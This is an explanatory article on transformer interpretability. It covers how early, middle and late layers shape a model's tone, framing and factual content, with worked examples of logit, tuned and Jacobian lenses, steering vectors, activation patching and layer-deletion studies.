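# What early, middle and late transformer layers do to a language model's tone, framing and factual content

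## What are layer groups, and how can researchers alter them?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design from 2017 that processes text through a stack of similar units called layers. The number of layers ranges from about a dozen in small models to 80 or more in large ones. While a model runs, researchers can read the numbers passed between any two layers, delete or overwrite them, and see how the model's output changes.

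Much of this work divides the layers into early, middle and late groups and gives each a role. In the usual account, which *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) repeats, early layers deal with the identity and grammar of words, middle layers build meaning from context, and late layers turn that meaning into a choice of next word. This account is older than today's chatbots, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that much of the evidence for it concerns BERT, an earlier kind of model that reads a sentence in both directions at once. Whether the account also shows where a reply gets its tone, framing and facts depends a good deal on how researchers intervene and what they measure.

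### One token's way through the stack

When a language model receives the question "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" (the correct answer is no), it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table called the embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token position. Each layer takes the current state as input and adds its output to it, so later layers can use information that much earlier layers added.

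A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, each of which copies information from the current and earlier positions into the current one. At the question mark, for instance, heads can bring in material from "Wall", "visible" and "Moon". In a decoder-only model, the kind at issue here, nothing ever flows back from later positions. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms each position separately. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the whole step in two lines:

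h' = h + attention(h)

h_next = h' + MLP(h')

Here h is the state entering the layer, h' is the state after attention, and h_next is the state passed to the next layer. The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling that modern models apply before attention and before the MLP. Some models, such as the Pythia family, run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input instead of one after the other.

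After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the model picks "No", it appends that token to the text and runs through the layers again to produce the next token.

"Late" therefore refers to a layer's position in the stack, not to the end of the reply. Every word of the answer passes through every layer. Each layer only adds to the state it receives, so the final state is the embedding plus the contributions of all the heads and MLPs. Ferrando and colleagues show that researchers can split the final scores into these individual contributions, but the split captures only direct effects. A layer also changes the input to all later layers, so a change at layer 5 of 28 passes through 23 more layers before it reaches the output, while a change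 at layer 27 passes through one.

### Relative depth, and the missing borders

A layer's number means little without the model's total number of layers. Layer 18 is three-quarters of the way up GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, but well below the middle of GPT-2 XL, which has 48. Researchers therefore use relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, the best layer for detecting whether an answer was right was layer 18 of 28 in one model and layer 21 of 32 in another, both at a relative depth of about 0.65.

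In practice, researchers often choose a layer partly by which tools are available and which layer gives better results. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) aimed at 60% depth in each model. For Gemma-2-27B, the ready-made tool for splitting a layer's state into features existed only for layers 10, 22 and 34. The researchers tried the last two and kept layer 22, at 47.8% depth, because the behaviour they wanted to study appeared more often there. In Llama-3.3-70B, their tool came from layer 50 (62.5%), but they steered at layer 33 (41.3%) because it gave better results. They acknowledge that choosing layers after seeing the outcome could bias the comparison.

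There is no agreed border between early, middle and late. Some studies simply cut the stack into thirds, as *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) does. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) sets its borders by layer number in a 28-layer model, with early layers up to 8, middle ones from 9 to 18 and late ones from 19 to 27, which comes to nearly the same thing. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, go by observed function instead and propose four stages:

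- detokenization, in which pieces of words and names combine into units;
- feature engineering, in which the model builds up meaning;
- prediction ensembling, in which many components together turn that meaning into candidate next words;
- residual sharpening, in which the last layers suppress what no longer fits.

The third stage begins around the midpoint. A layer at 60% depth is therefore a "middle" layer if the model is divided into thirds, but Lad and colleagues place it in the part of the model that is settling on a word. Two papers can seem to disagree about "the middle layers" even when their claims about each layer are compatible, and comparing where each paper draws the boundaries can show whether the dispute is real.

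### One question, six replies

The properties that researchers try to change are easy to confuse. Six invented replies to the Great Wall question help to distinguish them.

| Kind of reply | Example | Difference from the plain "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain "no" | "No. The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon." | – |
| Warm "no" | "What a lovely thing to wonder about! Sadly no, you couldn't see it from up there." | Tone |
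| "No", framed as a myth | "This is a popular myth. People were repeating it long before anyone had been to the Moon, and it is false." | Framing |
| False "yes" | "Yes. The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon." | Factual content |
| Evasion | "The Great Wall is a remarkable structure, and people have long wondered how it looks from far away." | Direct answering |
| Incoherent reply | "Wall the visible is Moon of wall wall no the bricks Moon is." | Coherence |

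Tone is the manner or emotional colour of a reply. Framing is the angle from which it presents the subject. The first reply presents the question as one about eyesight and distance, while the third presents it as an example of a popular error. Factual content consists of the claims someone could check. Direct answering means giving the information requested, without deflecting or hedging. The evasion doesn't do this, even though every statement in it is true. A coherent text is clear, consistent and responsive to the prompt.

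These categories overlap a little. A change of framing will often add factual claims, as the myth reply does by making a historical claim that the plain "no" does not. An evasion is readable but doesn't answer the question, and it might lose some points for coherence too. The false "yes" is the important case because it matches the plain "no" in tone, directness and clarity, so an experiment that measures only style or fluency cannot distinguish them.

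### Four ways to intervene

The bluntest method is to delete or swap layers. The model still runs without a layer because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the state that would have entered the missing layer goes straight to the next one. Lad and colleagues deleted layers one at a time and also swapped neighbouring layers (running them in the order 1-2-4-3-5, for example), without retraining the model. Deletion shows how much the model depends on a layer overall, but not which properties of the text the layer affects, because a layer's output mixes many of them.

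Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two similar prompts and copies an internal state from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying a layer's MLP output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that output carries information about the landmark. For the Great Wall, the second prompt could say "visible from the air", and the researcher could see which copied states move the scores from "No" to "Yes".

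Copying a healthy state into a spoiled run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a spoiled state into a healthy run tests whether the original state was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the answer needs two components together, restoring only one has no effect, but spoiling either one does damage. If either component is enough alone, restoring one brings the answer back, and spoiling only one does no damage. A patching result also holds only for the contrast between the chosen prompts, so it misses components that handle both landmarks in the same way.

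A third method adds a steering vector, a direction in the residual stream that stands for some property. The usual recipe for finding one is difference-in-means:

v = (mean state on target texts) − (mean state on neutral texts)

Izawa and colleagues took their version from an earlier work, *Persona Vectors*, by Chen and colleagues. To get a "humorous" vector they put 20 questions to the model under five pairs of standing instructions, one of each pair asking for jokes and the other for a serious answer. That gives 200 replies. They averaged the state at a given layer over all the words of the replies and subtracted one average from the other. What the two sets share, such as the subject matter, should mostly cancel out. While the model writes a new reply, they then replace the state h by

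h + αv

at every token, where α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. In a toy case with two numbers per state, humorous replies averaging (3, 1) and serious ones (1, 1) give v = (2, 0), and a strength of 2 adds (4, 0) to every state. The same α is not the same push everywhere, though, since it multiplies a vector whose length depends on the layer and the place of extraction. Comparing strengths across papers is mostly pointless for this reason.

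Finally, researchers can alter a single head. A layer's attention output is a sum with one term per head, so researchers can set one term to zero, or add a steering vector to it, and leave the others unchanged. Izawa and colleagues did both. Zero is not a neutral value for a head, and using it may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so some researchers substitute the head's average output. Other heads may also compensate for the change. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components replaced about 70% of a lost contribution, so an important head can look much less important than it is.

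### How researchers score the result

Researchers usually measure a deletion's effect by comparing the model's next-word predictions before and after it. Lad and colleagues report how often the top choice stays the same, and the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. Steering studies evaluate whole replies instead, usually with a judge, a second language model that scores them. Izawa and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini to give each reply a trait score from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100, and a separate coherency score on the same scale. They also checked the judge's scores against human ratings. *Persona Dosing* (2026) uses the same judge but averages over the possible scores, weighted by the judge's own probabilities, instead of taking the single score it outputs. It counts a setting as usable only if mean coherence is at least 75,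 while Izawa and colleagues use a threshold of 80. Bas and Novak, in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), add a score for relevance, which is the closest of the three to a measure of direct answering.

Izawa and colleagues count the absence of hallucinations, meaning invented facts, as part of their coherency score. A clear but false answer, such as the "yes" about the Great Wall, could therefore lose points, and a drop in coherency may reflect false claims as well as garbled text.

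Three automatic measures often accompany the judge:

- Perplexity, which is low when a model gives the text high probability. Izawa and colleagues feed the steered reply back into the unsteered model to compute it. A reply that repeats one phrase over and over can still do well.
- Knowledge tests, usually MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.
- Instruction-following tests such as IFEval, with demands that a program can verify, for example a minimum number of words.

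All three can miss a collapse in the quality of the text. None of them measures framing, and neither do the judge scores above, so researchers who want to know whether a layer affects the angle of a reply have to devise their own test. Results on one family of measures also don't translate into results on the other. For example, if a model keeps its top next word on random text after losing a layer, that is weak evidence that it would still answer warmly or correctly.

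### Reading a layer and controlling it

In many studies, researchers read a layer's state without changing it. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from that state. Another is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer. Reading a property from a layer does not show that the layer controls it. Ferrando and colleagues note that a probe's high accuracy shows a correlation between state and property, but leaves open whether the model uses that information in its predictions. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* reports mean scores for detecting errors on reasoning tests of 63.7 from the early third of layers, 75.6 from the middle third and 69.5 from the late third. Errors are therefore easiest to detect in the middle third, but these scores do not show where a change would prevent them.

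The best layer for reading a model's activations is sometimes a bad one for steering the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined two small models after extra training on a narrow subject, at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of depth. Tokens read from deeper layers revealed the subject more clearly, but steering worked best at the middle layer and got worse in deeper ones.

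*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) is the main contrary evidence. In its cross-model tests, a vocabulary readout predicted where steering would work, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.93. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 22 of 26 changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to a phrase about Paris, while the same experiment at layer 13, the midpoint, had no effect. The results most likely conflict because the steering targets differ. Replacing one place name with another is close to choosing an output token, which is what a vocabulary readout measures. There is no reason to expect the same when the target is warmth or a subject that influences a whole reply. A readout can therefore help researchers choose which layers to try, at least when the target is close to a choice of token, but they still need to test those layers.

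Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make the same demand when they discuss concepts in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Researchers at Anthropic had found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and even at pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz also required the direction to play a causal role. The Anthropic researchers tested this by holding it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction can drive the output. But the model never reaches that level by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much the direction contributes to an ordinary reply about San Francisco.

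## What does each layer seem to predict?

Researchers can apply a model's unembedding matrix to the state after any layer and see which tokens score highest. Much of the usual picture of early, middle and late layers comes from these readouts, which seem to show rough predictions at first that settle on a word near the end. The reliability of that picture depends on how the readout converts a middle layer's state into token scores. Researchers have used three main conversion methods since 2020, and these produce noticeably different results for the same layers.

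### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. It needs no training and fits in one line:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the state at some layer and token position, norm is the rescaling that the model applies after its last layer, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. Multiplying W_U by the rescaled state gives each token a score. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that they add up to 1. At the last layer, the result is the model's real output. At an earlier layer, the same calculation is equivalent to replacing everything the remaining layers would have added with zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

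A toy model with three layers, two-number states and a three-token vocabulary shows the arithmetic. Its prompt is the Great Wall question. The rows of W_U are (0, 3) for "The", (3, 0) for "Yes" and (0, −3) for "No". For simplicity, norm divides a state by its length.

Suppose the state after layer 1 is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so norm gives (0.6, 0.8). The score for "The" is 0 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and the scores for "Yes" and "No" are 1.8 and −2.4. Raising e to these powers gives 11.02, 6.05 and 0.09, which add up to 17.16, so "The" gets a probability of 11.02 / 17.16, or 64%. Suppose layer 2 then adds (1, −7) to the state and layer 3 adds (−4, −2).

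| After layer | State h | norm(h) | "The" | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 64% | 35% | 1% |
| 2 | (4, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1% | 64% | 35% |
| 3 | (0, −5) | (0, −1) | 0% | 5% | 95% |

The numbers in this table measure only how the state lines up with three fixed directions at each layer. They don't establish that the model starts with a bland opening word, leans towards the popular error and then corrects itself.

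The results on GPT-2 looked sensible enough to make such stories attractive. nostalgebraist's main example was a 48-layer version processing the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. The next layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, although some tokens skipped a phase. By the middle layers, the model's final choice was often already among the top candidates. Later layers also revised early guesses. After "an aut", the readout changed from "oreceptor" to "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". These revisions didn't always help. After "model with 175", the readout changed from "million" to a comma, but the actual text had "billion".

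### When directions change meaning between layers

A transformer's design doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work. *interpreting GPT* notes that a model could rotate its states at every layer and still do the same computation. Suppose the toy model rotates its layer-2 state by a quarter turn, storing (3, 4) instead of (4, −3), and layer 3 compensates by adding (−3, −9). The final state is still (0, −5) and the answer is still "No" at 95%. But the logit lens at layer 2 now gives "The" 64%, the same as at layer 1, so someone reading it would conclude that layer 2 had done nothing.

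Such rotations are less likely in real models because each layer adds to the existing state, which makes it easy to leave a direction alone, and because the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. These tendencies vary a lot from model to model. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a version of the lens that keeps the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers, but GPT-2's readouts almost never looked like the input. With the same tool, the claim that "early layers still hold the input word" could therefore appear true for one model and false for another.

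Belrose and colleagues traced the trouble to two causes. The later layers add something that is far from zero on average, so replacing it with zero leaves the lens with an unusual state to interpret. The pattern of variation in the states also drifts with depth, and it often changes sharply at the final layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a separate matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

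tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

In the rotated toy model, setting A to the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and b to 0 turns (3, 4) back into (4, −3), and the lens again gives "Yes" 64%. For a real model, nobody knows the right matrix in advance, so Belrose and colleagues start from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and adjust A and b over 250 training steps to bring the lens output as close as possible to the model's final output. The model stays frozen during this training.

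The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth, and with far less bias towards particular tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured against the model's real output. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared, which have 160 million and 12 billion parameters. A causal test also gave the tuned lens some support, because removing the directions that most influenced it tended to change the model's real output disproportionately too.

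However, training a lens to reproduce the final output can hide intermediate predictions, because it rewards the lens for showing the final output early. If states like (4, −3) usually end in "No", training will push A and b to produce "No" at layer 2, and the intermediate lean towards "Yes" will vanish from the readout. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt had the answer "red", which the model could reach only through an unstated "Mars". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onward, while the logit lens gave "Mars" first and "red" later. The paper also found that in the first third of the model, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage came from the constant b, which is the same for every prompt. A good score there shows that the lens has learned which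 tokens are common, but it is little evidence of what an early layer has worked out from the text.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens and the tuned lens are now mostly useful as points of comparison, although researchers still use the logit lens because it takes almost no compute. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a replacement called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Like the tuned lens, it uses a matrix for each layer, but it obtains the matrix by measuring what the rest of the model does to a small change at that layer.

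Imagine nudging one of the numbers in the state at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at that position, and, through attention, at later positions t' as well. The table of all these shifts per unit of nudge is called a Jacobian. For a single prompt it mixes the general effect of a direction with whatever that prompt happens to use it for, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

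J_ℓ = average over t, t' ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The average is taken over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, from text similar to pretraining data. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because the average includes all later positions, a high score for a token means that the state tends to make the model produce that token now or at some later point. The score doesn't specifically measure which token comes next, and through most of the network the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. On prompts with a known unstated step, such as "Mars", it found the step more often than the other two. On multi-step questions, removing the direction it assigned to that step also changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction assigned by either older lens.

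In one example, the prompt to Sonnet 4.5 is "Count to five and introspect deeply," and the model outputs only the count. The middle-layer readouts contain words for the task (counting) and for progress through it ("halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output). "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank near the top. In the last few layers, the next output token, such as the next number, replaces these words. For most of the stack, then, the leading tokens describe the situation and are not candidates for the next position, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer holds a better prediction of the next word than the layer before it.

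### Where the borders fall in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by percentage of depth. Up to roughly 38%, the J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly make no sense. Between about 38% and 92%, they contain abstract concepts that often persist over several tokens. Above 92%, they switch to what the model is about to output. The J-lens's accuracy at predicting the next token is near zero in most of the early layers, climbs slowly through the middle and jumps in the final few.

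These borders don't divide the model into equal thirds. Layers between 67% and 92% depth would fall in the last third, but their readouts still contain intermediate concepts, and the next token dominates the readout in less than a tenth of the model. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 was given the prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout ranked 21 first at about 71% depth, 42 about eight points later, and the answer, 49, only in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues then changed each value inside the model. Changing the 21 altered the answer only at around 71% depth, changing the 42 only at around 79%, and changing the 49 only in the last few layers. In this example, the readout correctly showed where each value affected the answer.

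The lower border is less certain. The J-lens compares each layer with the final one, and the early layers are the furthest away, so a blank readout there might be a failure of the lens. To test the border without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and put the result in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the model's internal state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. The change was gradual, happening mostly between about 21% and 42%. The experiment doesn't settle whether earlier layers hold concepts that the lens misses.

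Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they set the upper border after looking at the data and have no principled definition of the difference between an intermediate concept and a planned output. The next token sometimes appears in the middle layers too. They also say that sampling only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are.

### What happens without the readable part

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of states that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, usually 25 or fewer. The J-space part of the model's states accounts for at most 10% of their variation.

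They tested that by suppressing it in Sonnet 4.5. They found the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position in a band of layers, and removed the state's component along each one. They left in place the directions for any tokens among the normal run's ten most likely outputs, so that the damage would not come merely from blocking the word the model was about to produce. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

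| Tasks | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU), judging sentiment or grammar, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage | Essentially none, even with the heavy version |
| Two-step factual questions | From nearly perfect to near zero with the heavy version |
| Trivia answered in free text, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets, decoding a cipher | Well below the intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
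| School mathematics | Much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly |

A natural explanation for the last row is that a model that writes "21" in its output can read it back at the next token, so it depends less on carrying the number through its layers.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not need the J-space, but the evidence is mixed. Without the J-space, the model could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions and find facts in a passage, but both tasks include the right answer in the prompt. It did much worse on free-text trivia, where it had to supply the answer itself. A separate experiment also suggests that recalling simple facts can involve the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the J-lens direction for one country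 with that of another, the model's answers about the country's capital, language and other basic facts changed to match in 42 of 48 trials. The same exchange worked in none of 48 trials on relations between small numbers. It would be more accurate to say that the model can still recognise a correct answer without the J-space but often can't produce one, and even that depends on the kind of fact.

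Gurnee and colleagues also tested how the J-space affects tone. They suppressed it only between 38% and 54% depth and asked the models to describe their stream of consciousness. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still wrote fluently, but sensory and emotional language largely gave way to a detached, mechanical register. The same happened when the models were asked to describe the feelings of someone opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The replies stayed detailed and on topic but read more like a log of events. Disturbances of the same size in other directions left the register nearly unchanged. In a story-writing test, suppression lowered the rated quality only slightly. A change confined to part of the middle layers can therefore flatten the tone and leave the text coherent, but only within a fairly narrow range. Suppressing more directions, or suppressing them in later layers,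 tended to make replies incoherent, and in Haiku 4.5 coherence broke down before the register changed at all.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's tests on its own models. The company invited outside comments, collected in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work. They welcomed the results but objected that an early draft had not shown the abrupt, all-or-nothing entry of information that their theory predicts. Anthropic later added the country-blending experiment, among other analyses, and they accept it as evidence of this abrupt entry. They still consider it unclear whether the limits on the J-space resemble those in people. Their comments review the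 evidence without adding new measurements. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed a commentary that includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. Anthropic has released code for the lens, so other groups can check whether the borders at 38% and 92% hold outside Claude.

### Visible tokens that do nothing, and hidden ones that matter

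If a lens shows "Spanish" at 60% depth while a model reads a Spanish text, that doesn't reveal whether the model is using this information for its current task, such as choosing which language to write in. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on eight passages by swapping the J-lens direction for the passage's language with that of another language, such as French. When asked to name the language, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks.

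Just as often, a model uses information that the J-lens does not show. To continue a text with fixed line lengths, a model has to track how many characters it has used. In eleven such passages, Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, yet numbers were essentially absent from the J-lens readouts, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the readouts, and the same replacement changed one answer from 46 to 65. The model had the information in both cases, but the information took a form that the lens could display only when the question called for it.

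Tone follows the same pattern as the line count. In one test, the model read the same passage after being asked either what the next word would be or what tone the passage had. The name of the tone appeared at several positions when the question was about tone and at few or none when it was about the next word, even though the predicted word fitted the tone both times. Passages with a marked register or dialect gave the same result. Failing to find "formal" or "cheerful" in the middle layers therefore does not show that the model sets tone elsewhere.

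*interpreting GPT*, the first work on the logit lens, found a milder version of the problem. It gave GPT-2 a text that explains one meaning of "plasma" and then begins to introduce another with the same phrase. The model correctly repeated "plasma" at the end, but the word ranked low in the readouts until the very last layers. Because the model had to copy the word from earlier in the text, it must have kept it in some form that the lens could not read at that position.

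The J-lens also has only one direction per token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens appears in fragments, if at all. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and a concept with no short name may not appear in any recognisable form. Gurnee and colleagues built an experimental variant with directions for whole words, which recovered "blackmail" but sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, much like the tuned lens. Even the standard lens produces some readouts they could not interpret, and they have not measured how often this happens.

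The same token can also serve different purposes at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that hint at something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name the country, or name a country that the text was *not* about. They kept only the 63 prompts on which the unaltered model did both correctly. Removing the J-lens direction for "France" between 75% and 92% depth made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it between 38% and 54% hardly affected naming, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Although the lens prints the same word at both depths, the model needs the direction in the lower band to identify which country to avoid, while in the upper band the direction helps produce the word.

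## What breaks when layers are removed or reordered?

Besides using vocabulary readouts to see which words a layer's state points towards, researchers can delete the layer to see how much the rest of the model depends on it. Lad and colleagues removed each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, testing the models on one million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. The first version of their paper, in 2024, covered GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models. A June 2025 revision adds Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, but the main deletion and swap results still come from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. These have between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

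### One layer at a time

Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. That range can't include changes to the first layer, because deleting it or swapping it with the second wrecked the predictions of every model, whatever its size or family. The entropy of the predictions became very high, so the probability was spread thinly over many tokens instead of being concentrated on one repeated word. Text sampled from such predictions would look much like the garbled reply about the Great Wall.

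The effects of disturbing the last layers varied more between models. In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as destructive as disturbing the first, but GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions after the same swap. In the middle layers, all the models tolerated both deletion and swapping well, and swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the layers' computations can run in either order, though they want more experiments before relying on it.

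Agreement of 72–95% on single tokens doesn't guarantee an unchanged reply. The models predicted each token from the real preceding text, so one bad prediction could not affect the next. When a model writes a reply, it has to continue from its own words. If each token had an independent 95% chance of matching the intact model's choice, the chance of fourteen matches in a row would be just under half (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49). At 72%, the chance of just two matches in a row would be about half. These figures don't measure damage, because a different word may be just as good. Removing one layer also takes out a larger share of a 12-layer model (8%) than of a 48-layer one (2%), which may account for some of the spread.

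Three standard tests showed a similar trend: HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending to a passage; ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions; and LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage. None of these tests requires a full reply or measures tone or framing.

### Why a missing middle layer often costs little

The main reason is probably the residual stream. Take two neighbouring layers, and let f and g be what each adds to the state h that enters the pair:

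intact: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

f deleted: h + g(h)

order swapped: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

If f and g are small compared with h, each layer receives nearly the same input in every version. Deleting f then removes f(h) and changes little else. Swapping f and g changes even less, because both contributions are still added, only slightly altered. This matches the finding that swaps do less harm than deletions. Without the running sum, the model would lack this protection, because each layer would receive only the previous layer's output.

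Lad and colleagues hypothesize that training uses this freedom to build many shallow sub-networks that work in parallel, so that no single route is essential. This is consistent with the backup components that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

Nearby layers also hold similar states. Lad and colleagues compared them with CKA, a score that is high when two layers arrange the same set of inputs in a similar way, and found blocks of mutually similar layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. This similarity doesn't show that the layers are redundant, because a state can gain something new while barely changing direction. Suppose the state entering a layer has length 100 and the layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the old and new states is 100/√(100² + 10²), or about 0.995, even though the layer has added a direction that the old state did not contain.

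A layer can also be dispensable for most tokens but necessary for the few that determine whether a reply is correct, and averages over ordinary text can hide this. Suppose deleting a layer changes the top choice at two positions in a 40-token worked answer to an arithmetic problem, leaving 95% agreement. Nobody will notice if the changes affect a comma and the word "so", but if one of them affects a digit in an intermediate result, the final answer will be wrong.

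### The evidence for four stages

The pattern of damage led Lad and colleagues to propose their four stages, from detokenization to residual sharpening. Deleting layers separates the sensitive layers at either end from the robust ones in the middle, but it can't establish the border between building features and assembling predictions, because that border lies within the robust middle. The case for it depends on other measurements.

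**Detokenization.** Attention heads in early layers attend mostly to the closest preceding tokens, and this preference fades with depth. To find heads that join the pieces of long words, Lad and colleagues compared sequences ending in a four-token word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences that did not. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of the word to the last piece, which attends most strongly to the first. The head doesn't do this on the other sequences.

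They treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. That would explain why removing it is so destructive, since all later layers would receive states unlike those in training. This view is probably too simple, though, because Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs that the smallest version of GPT-2 already begins joining words in its first attention layer.

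Their method needs no prompts. In GPT-2, each starting state is the sum of a token vector e and a position vector p. A head in the first layer therefore scores the link from the current token i to an earlier token j as follows, leaving out normalisation:

score(i, j) = (e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j) + b (e_j + p_j)

W and b come from the head's weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms, and the term e_i W e_j measures how strongly one token draws attention to another regardless of their positions. Kamoda and colleagues set the current token to "iens" and ranked all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, the top two were " sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top tokens in the same head were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

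To check that these examples weren't just lucky, the researchers compared each head's scores with how often pairs of tokens occur together in web text. Head 7 reached 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while four of the twelve heads scored below 0.5. The position terms favour nearby tokens, so a head that combines both effects will attend to a token that is close by and likely to occur with the current one, which is what joining a split word requires.

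This explains only part of the process. Kamoda and colleagues have not found what switches the mechanism off for words that are already a single token and need no joining. They also examined just one layer of one small model, and their split into six terms relies on features of GPT-2 that many newer models lack. Still, if the first layer both converts the embeddings and starts joining tokens into words, deleting it disrupts both, and we can't tell from the collapse how much each contributes.

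**Feature engineering.** For the next stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, for example "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. This pattern is clear, but accuracy stayed below 65% at every depth, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Logit-lens readouts from the same layers did not yet clearly favor one next word, so the model seems to have information about meaning there before it settles on a prediction.

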